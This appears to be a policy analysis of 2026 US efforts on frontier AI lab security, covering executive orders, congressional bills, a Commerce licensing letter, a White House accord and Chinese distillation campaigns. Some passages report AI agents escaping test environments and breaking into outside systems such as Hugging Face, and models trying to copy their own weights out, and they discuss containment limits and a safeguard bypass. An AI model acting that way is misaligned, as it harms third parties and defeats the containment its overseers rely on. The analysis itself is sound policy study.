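Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described a remarkable change in the debate after April, most noticeably among senior Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. The Frontier Model Forum argued that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump, but it agreed that they posed credible risks, especially with the rise of distillation by rivals.

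If Mythos was exceptional, the government could concentrate on protecting one model at one company, but if it was on trend, several labs would soon hold equally dangerous weights, and a spy could choose the lab with the weakest defences. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino leaned towards the second view. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities, and put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind. A lag that short would limit the value of a theft, because a Chinese lab might build its own equivalent within the year.

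Rosen and Covino thought that most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable to capable states and criminals. They made three requests about theft and sabotage:

- the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI should speed up technical standards for high-security data centres, with research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware;
- those agencies and industry should run a small pilot of secure inference, meaning the use of a trained model inside a highly protected facility, to find out whether it works and what it costs;
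- the NSA should extend its existing partnerships with industry to AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights, and offer voluntary help with detecting threats.

The pilot might be the most useful of the three, because nobody has good public figures for what the upper security levels cost. It would also be much cheaper to build than a secure training site. But all three requests describe a partnership, so a lab that put speed first could ignore them. They also focus on buildings and computers. Rosen and Covino listed algorithmic insights among the assets at risk, but none of the three measures would stop a researcher from giving those insights away.

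They also wanted CAISI to test models that companies use internally but have not released. Existing agreements seemed to cover only models intended for the public, although a lab's internal models are often its most capable and would be the most valuable to steal.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its third section gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

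The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model it was developing met the definition. If the model did, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The company and the government would choose together which partners got early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences.

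The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A lab that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order.

The order contains very little about theft from labs. Its opening policy statement includes protecting American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the instructions that follow requires an agency to help labs guard their weights. The framework must include cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, but these apply to the access companies give the government. If the NSA found a model dangerous enough to be a covered frontier model, the company could still keep it on a badly protected server.

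Two other provisions might help indirectly. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute repairs, presumably including some for software that labs use. The attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that priority would not cover a spy who broke into a lab without using AI.

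Trump's order was less demanding of companies on lab security than Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report how they protected their model weights. Under Trump's order, the government could get detailed information about a model's hacking ability but might not learn how well its owner protected it.

### Three proposals for Congress

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day Trump signed the order. The paper called for Congress to require companies to "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". OpenAI and six other companies had promised this in nearly the same words at the White House in 2023, but OpenAI now proposed making it law. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership and for exemption from state rules on frontier model security. The 2026 paper still called for federal law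 to override state laws on frontier safety, but in exchange OpenAI accepted federal duties with "enforceable consequences".

The security requirement is one sentence long and sets no level of protection. The reporting rule next to it may also have a gap. Companies would have to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", including unauthorised access to sensitive weights. If "deployed" means released to customers, a company might not have to report the theft of an unreleased model, which the security requirement is supposed to prevent. OpenAI may not have intended the gap, since the blueprint elsewhere treats internal use as deployment too.

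OpenAI also proposed that outside organisations carry out regular technical assessments, including of the security of frontier models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan's (2026) detailed commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasted this with Anthropic's June proposal to let the government block or reverse a release. Both companies had moved well beyond voluntary testing, but they disagreed about release, not theft.

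Khan worried mainly that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had the methods and assessors it needed, companies might have no working rules to follow for some years. Khan also doubted that the government needed private assessors, because there were only about five frontier labs and it could inspect them itself. This argument seems especially strong for security inspections, which depend partly on classified knowledge of how foreign spies work.

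On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act and asked for comments before introducing it, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill's main duties would apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan that covered the cybersecurity of their model weights.

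The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists a maximum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. That would be nearly three-quarters of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The proposal is a mandate, but each company would write its own security target, so a lab could keep its promise by promising only SL2 and achieving it.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the developer's plan was good enough to address catastrophic risks and whether the developer was following it. Whether the audit covered defences against theft by a foreign state would largely depend on whether the auditor regarded such theft as one of those risks. The draft also orders the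 Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report on whether existing protections for weights are sufficient. Legislators would therefore pass the law before they had the evidence for setting a security level.

For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a plan that covers the security of their weights, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought such laws would be the most affected. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its treatment of state laws. The draft looks better on lab security alone, because it adds regular audits to a similar duty, though states would lose the power to demand more.

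Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is narrower and more precise. She introduced it on 2 June. Any company that supplied a frontier model to the Defense Department would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to:

- attempted thefts, and serious weaknesses that could lead to one;
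- a model's own attempts to copy its weights out of the company;
- foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or intellectual property, including through insiders;
- tampering with training data or with suppliers' products.

The third item could cover algorithmic insights, which none of the other June documents protected.

The duty would cover models that the company developed or hosted, whether or not the Defense Department used them. It would therefore reach a lab's research network, which Anthropic's 2025 procurement request did not. But the reporting clause would not require better protection, so a contractor with poor security would still comply if it reported each theft on time.

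| Document | Duty concerning weights | Who has the duty | What happens if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Protect unreleased weights; report unauthorised access | Companies, probably frontier developers | "Enforceable consequences", not specified |
| Great American AI Act draft | Publish and follow a security plan; hire auditors | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Fines of up to $1 million a day; court orders |
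| S. 4656 | Report thefts, attempts and serious weaknesses within 72 hours | Suppliers of frontier models to the Defense Department | They break their contract |

On the scale of government roles, S. 4656 counts as a procurement condition, while OpenAI's blueprint and the draft act count as mandates. None of the three specifies which attackers a lab must withstand.

### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

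The government was worried about misuse of the service, not theft. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

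CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in the Free Press Journal. If accurate, that supports the company, though strong safeguards can still have a serious vulnerability.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that makes a company apply for a licence immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign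 military intelligence will get hold of an item.

The law firm found several weaknesses in the case. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

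On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back in use worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

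Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal case, but criticised it for acting without a published standard. He argued that if officials want to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should decide when they may do so and by what process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order unprecedented and noted that the administration had until then taken a hands-off approach to exports of AI models. It warned that without broader rules, Commerce might have to rely on further private orders to individual companies. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

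Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed.

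The ban on foreign staff came closest to a lab security measure, because it determined who inside the company could work with a model. But it was crude: it excluded people by nationality, without checking whether they posed a risk, and did not restrict American insiders. Rozenshtein noted that it might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Over time, a rule like this could drive away the foreign researchers American labs depend on.

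The letter also makes it harder to call the arrangements in Trump's order voluntary. The order's ban on licensing applied only to what its third section authorised, so Commerce could still impose a licence under export law. According to Sacks, Anthropic turned down an informal request and then received the letter. A lab that gets a similar request about early access or its security now has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

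## July to December 2026: the White House accord and bills with binding duties

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Most earlier proposals for securing labs had aimed to keep thieves out. For the rest of the year, American legislators paid more attention to the risk of models escaping, and many wanted to impose binding duties on companies.

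### From thieves getting in to models getting out

Other companies besides OpenAI had incidents to report. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

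One early response in Congress was a House "kill switch" bill of 23 July, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment means measures that keep a model within the systems its developer intends it to use. In September, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, told California officials to explore a kill switch.

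Containment drew more attention than theft partly because companies had admitted to these break-ins, whereas nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights by the end of 2025. The victim of a break-in by an agent also tends to know about it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI soon faced a class action over Hugging Face. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copies a model, the theft may go unnoticed, and there may be nobody to sue. The risk of lawsuits therefore gives a lab more reason to control its agents than to keep out spies, even if a theft would harm the public more.

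Some defences work against both problems. The draft SL5 standard would put a lab's research on a network with no outside connection, making it harder for a spy to copy weights out or for an agent to reach another company's servers. Limiting what each account can do also helps with both, because an agent that gets hold of an engineer's password can do much of what a bribed engineer could. Senator Gillibrand's military AI bill had already linked the two problems in June with a requirement that defence suppliers report a model's attempts to copy its own weights.

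An agent can do damage without taking its weights anywhere, by sending commands from the lab's servers to someone else's. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second on outgoing data would make stealing a large model take months, but it would still let an agent send a thousand 100-byte commands every second. Shielded rooms and background checks on staff also do little to contain a model, and training a model to stay within its task does nothing to stop a researcher from selling its weights.

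Officials who want a reliable kill switch for AI models have a strong reason to care about theft, because shutting down a lab's model doesn't stop stolen copies. If a spy copied a dangerous model's weights a month before the government ordered the lab to turn it off, the copy could keep running even if the lab obeyed within an hour.

Both problems may also have a common cause. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-in. According to Duball's summary, the newspaper had seen company emails, and executives wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The report is better evidence than the anonymous account a former OpenAI researcher gave Gladstone in 2025, although it concerns model testing, not theft. It supports the view that labs sometimes know about weaknesses but prioritize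 speed.

### Compulsory review by the NSA

On 18 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The agency would evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Trump's Executive Order 14409 had invited developers in June to take part in a similar process, but it was voluntary and covered only hacking.

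Although the bill has "security" in its name, as Mills describes it, it would require developers to give the NSA access for testing. Mills mentions no duty to protect labs against intruders. A lab could therefore pass or fail the review based on how dangerous its model is, regardless of how well the lab is secured.

A review tied to release could also come too late to prevent the most harmful thefts. A company may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and a spy would want the model from the day training ends.

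The review could even add to the risk. Every government tester with access is another person a foreign service might recruit, and if the NSA took its own copy of the weights, there would be two places to guard. Testing the model on the lab's own servers would avoid the extra copy and bring NSA specialists on site, where they could also test the lab's defences. Rosen and Covino had already suggested that the NSA offer labs voluntary help with detecting threats, and a compulsory review would be a convenient time to offer it.

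### A duty of care in the Senate

Meanwhile, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms, which Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

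Cruz's position had changed considerably since 2024, when he attacked Biden's reporting duty, a much weaker measure than a power to block releases. But he had cancelled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and he described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

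A duty of care could cover theft, depending on its wording. Gladstone's 2024 plan expressly included safeguarding weights, so someone harmed by a stolen model could have sued the company that lost it. A duty about how a company designs its products would cover theft less clearly. A lab's lawyers could say that the product was safe as designed and that a thief later removed the safeguards. Critics could reply that a careful developer expects thieves to try this, but settling the point might take years in court.

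### The accord of 29 September

President Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was his administration's new name for all AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

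webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a detailed account of the text. Each company agreed to four "layers" of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
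- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that breaks its promise may look bad but faces no penalty under the accord. On the scale of government roles, the accord is a weak partnership, much like the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

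The accord is weaker on theft than those earlier commitments. In 2023 seven companies promised to protect their unreleased weights and guard against insider threats. Neither promise appears in webindia123's account of the 2026 text. The accord mentions cybersecurity, but only in reference to a model's ability to attack computers. A lab could satisfy all four layers and still leave its weights on a badly protected server, because the auditors would check whether the promised controls worked, and those controls do not include protection against spies.

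The accord was a missed opportunity to address a weakness in AI chips. The SL5 Task Force had found that the chips do not adequately protect a model from an attacker with physical access, and that labs cannot fix this without the chipmaker. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, signed the accord alongside several of its biggest customers, but they made no promise about this weakness.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's view is consistent with the accord, which allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

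The administration has since added deadlines. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that the White House's AI task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies would also form their internal safety teams by then, and that minimum standards for the internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check. The January standards could also add protection against theft, because the companies have already agreed to outside audits and would only need to widen them.

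### Can outsiders judge a frontier model?

At the signing, Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive", according to Duball.

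These arguments are more persuasive against safety tests than against a security duty. Judging whether a model might help build a weapon is a new and difficult skill, but the government has decades of practice at breaking into networks and vetting people. An inspector can find an unguarded copy of the weights without understanding how the model works. A security rule can also last longer if it specifies which attackers a company must withstand but not how. A duty to withstand a foreign state's best hackers would still make sense three generations of models later, though companies would have to keep improving their defences to meet it. Catching offenders afterwards is even less useful for theft than for ordinary misuse, because arresting a spy does not get the weights back.

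Supporters of compulsory rules mostly distrusted the companies' incentives. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that developers "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Alex Pascal, who heads a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, argued that developers were making unsafe decisions in a race whose harms fell on the American people, and wanted legal liability as well as regulation. The Institute for Progress had used the same reasoning, about a narrower range of harms, when it expected too little spending on security.

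In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block or reverse a release. Its position became harder to read in October, when *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The dispute over the draft was again about release rather than theft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

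### FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR

By early December Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still require stricter security than Congress did.

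| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | What developers would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation and possible blocking, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability and possible blocking |
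| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence that they must have before releasing an advanced model |

Public debate about the bills has focused on testing and release. How well the bills would prevent theft depends on whether developers must meet a security standard they didn't write themselves, and whether the people who check compliance know how spies work.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest connection to weights, through the draft it came from. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original version, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, their discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. That draft would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety plan covering the cybersecurity of their weights. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill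 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements, with heavier duties for larger developers.

If the revised bill keeps the draft's approach, a developer would choose its own level of protection and an independent organisation would check whether it had met that level. Without binding federal standards, this arrangement is weak against spies, because an auditor could certify that a lab had reached the SL2 level it promised even if its model needed SL4. The audits would still catch a company that promised strong protection and failed to provide it, which neither the White House accord nor the 2023 commitments could reliably do.

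The SAFE AI Act could be much stricter. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, stressed the value of "an outside set of eyes".

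Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. The earlier test is a better time to consider the risk of theft, because the new weights are already valuable and the lab can still decide how widely to share them among its staff. Government evaluators could also draw on classified knowledge of foreign hackers, which private auditors usually lack.

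But the regulator's standards for models might not cover the security of the buildings where they are kept. If the standards dealt only with dangerous capabilities, evaluators might work beside an unguarded server for a year with no power to act. If the regulator also required something like SL4, the SAFE AI Act would resemble the strictest of the four models that RAND described in 2025, with permanent inspectors added. The inspectors would need careful vetting, since a person who moved between several labs could learn more of their secrets than any single employee.

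Two of the draft's other ideas affect theft indirectly. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. This would give a lab a strong reason to contain its agents, but a court might not treat a foreign spy's deliberate use of a stolen copy as an unintended action of the model. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improved, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A slower pace would give labs more time to build defences, but it would also make each theft more damaging to the country, because a rival not bound by the limit could keep improving the stolen model at full speed.

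Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the main rules would not start until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues called this a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The delay would be more reasonable for physical security, since secure buildings and hardware take years to build, but labs could separate access rights and reduce the number of copies within months.

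Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on a licence. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. A licence is a powerful tool because a company cannot earn money from a model it cannot release, and a legislator could easily make good security one of the conditions. Without such a condition, a lab with poor security could obtain the licence, as it could have under the 2024 proposal by Romney and three other senators. A licence for release would also put little pressure on a company that kept its best model for internal research.

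### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models do what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

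Before training is a good time for a lab to pause for security. The weights do not exist yet, so nobody can steal them, and strengthening defences then also makes it harder for a saboteur to plant a backdoor during the run.

The delay did not bind anyone else. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which suggests that one company can do little to slow the race alone. The estimate measures only the effect on progress. Six weeks of security work could still be worthwhile, because a lab can fix a serious flaw in an afternoon once it makes the work a priority. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to have reasonable protections in place before training began. Anthropic followed the same order by choice, and it alone decides when its defences are good enough to start.

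## From catastrophic risk to competition with China

Federal policy appears to have moved since 2023 from AI safety, which roughly means giving models human values, to AI security, which means protecting them from threats such as cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Advocates' reasons for protecting labs have also partly shifted, from preventing a catastrophe to keeping America ahead of China. But the rivalry argument predates this shift, and the fear of catastrophe has persisted.

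### The same authors at different dates

The table compares what three organisations wrote over time, including two White House memorandums on AI and national security. Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Document | Harm it puts first | Who the thief is |
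|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Upheaval in economies and national security | "Highly resourced malicious cyber actors" |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Misuse, though it treats damage to export controls as most critical | "Bad actors" and foreign adversaries |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | None stated | Sophisticated hackers "with strategic aims" |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | China overtaking the United States | China and "other malign actors" |
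| White House commitments, July 2023 | Misuse | Hackers and insiders |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | "Sophisticated threats" |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Loss of the American lead | Foreign states |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Loss of American dominance | Hackers and insiders |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Attacks on computer systems, then theft of intellectual property | "Adversaries" |
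| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Loss of military superiority | Not named; distillation is the only method mentioned |

OpenAI changed the most. Its March 2024 comment on open weights discussed catastrophic risks at length and concluded that OpenAI could not rule them out but was not certain they were imminent. It described state-backed hackers as users who had abused OpenAI's models, not as people who might steal the weights. A year later, Lehane began with a quotation from Trump about American dominance and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

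Anthropic's argument changed less than the claim implies. Its 2023 post didn't mention terrorists or biological weapons. In 2025 it reported "concerning improvements" in its newest model's ability to support some aspects of biological weapons development, but it used this to argue for government testing. Its main argument for lab security was that a theft would undermine export controls.

NSM-25 is the best evidence that the change was not due only to Trump or DeepSeek, because it shows that the White House had already adopted the rivalry argument under Biden. He signed it on 24 October 2024, less than a year after his 2023 order, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office and about three months before DeepSeek released R1. The memorandum made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".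 It gave intelligence officials 90 days to recommend ways to improve detection of such threats. It also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would reveal training techniques or algorithmic improvements, which the 2023 order had not protected.

### DeepSeek and the renamed institutes

DeepSeek made the rivalry argument much more persuasive. Its R1 model appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of around $6 million. In April 2025, Fist, of the Institute for Progress, discussed in testimony to a House committee whether R1 had been a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

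R1's implications for lab security were unclear, since DeepSeek could have built it without stealing anything. If DeepSeek had copied American models, the labs had something to defend, though perhaps not in the way RAND had in mind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. A House committee later called this "highly likely", according to testimony to Congress by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute.

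OpenAI and Anthropic also drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's R1 model. OpenAI's Lehane treated it as a measure of how close China was to the United States in AI. Anthropic said that R1 had no capabilities that directly threatened national security, but that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. A company could therefore cite R1 in an argument based on either competition with China or catastrophic risk.

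The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in the same period. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Anthropic asked Washington in March to preserve the American institute, but in June the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The institutes' work changed less than their new names suggest. Britain's institute dropped bias and free speech but kept working on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI was supposed to concentrate on these dangers too. It also took on assessing rival countries' AI systems, which fits the claim about China better than any of the changes at the British institute.

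### Copying through the front door

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed large attempts to copy their models through distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* collects the details. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer might also reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to hide it.

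MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and focused on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades to train its own model.

None of this required breaking into a lab. The disclosures are good evidence that Chinese companies wanted the capabilities of American models, but they reveal little about whether spies were stealing weights. They might even be slight evidence against theft, since a company that already had Claude's weights would have less need for thousands of fake accounts. But Chinese intelligence could have stolen the weights without sharing them with companies.

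The government treated distillation as a form of theft anyway. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that he objected partly because foreign companies could sell products that seemed comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and partly because they could strip out the original models' security protections.

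A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would require it to publish a list of them. A senior Commerce official and a committee drawn from several departments would decide by majority vote whether to restrict exports to each company. The president could also choose to freeze a company's assets.

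Kratsios mostly offered help to the American labs, including information about the attackers and advice on defences. Labs also wanted to warn each other, but their lawyers worried that sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law. Just Security recommended official guidance like the 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information.

In NSPM-11, issued on 5 June, Trump went further on ordinary lab security than he had in his executive order three days before. The memorandum gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These might include staff vetting, test attacks, joint research and better protection for data centres, which are many of the things RAND thought labs would need from the state to reach SL5. The memorandum named only distillation as a threat, but most of this help would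 be more useful against spies and insiders.

Penalties for the Chinese companies came more slowly. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any of them on its export blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that could expose how Claude reasoned.

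A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the campaign against distillation to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. That unease may explain some of the political interest, but the accusations could still be true. A better objection in the spring was that the public evidence came from the companies that said they were victims. In November, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review published in AsiaOne, found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. It covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. How much the Chinese models gain from this is still hard to measure.

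### Rivalry before DeepSeek, catastrophe after it

RAND included states among the attackers from the beginning, and its top security level exists only because of them. But its 2024 study is subtitled *Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*, and a document that names state attackers isn't necessarily about competition. A foreign state can be the most capable thief even if the worst result of a theft would be a terrorist using the model.

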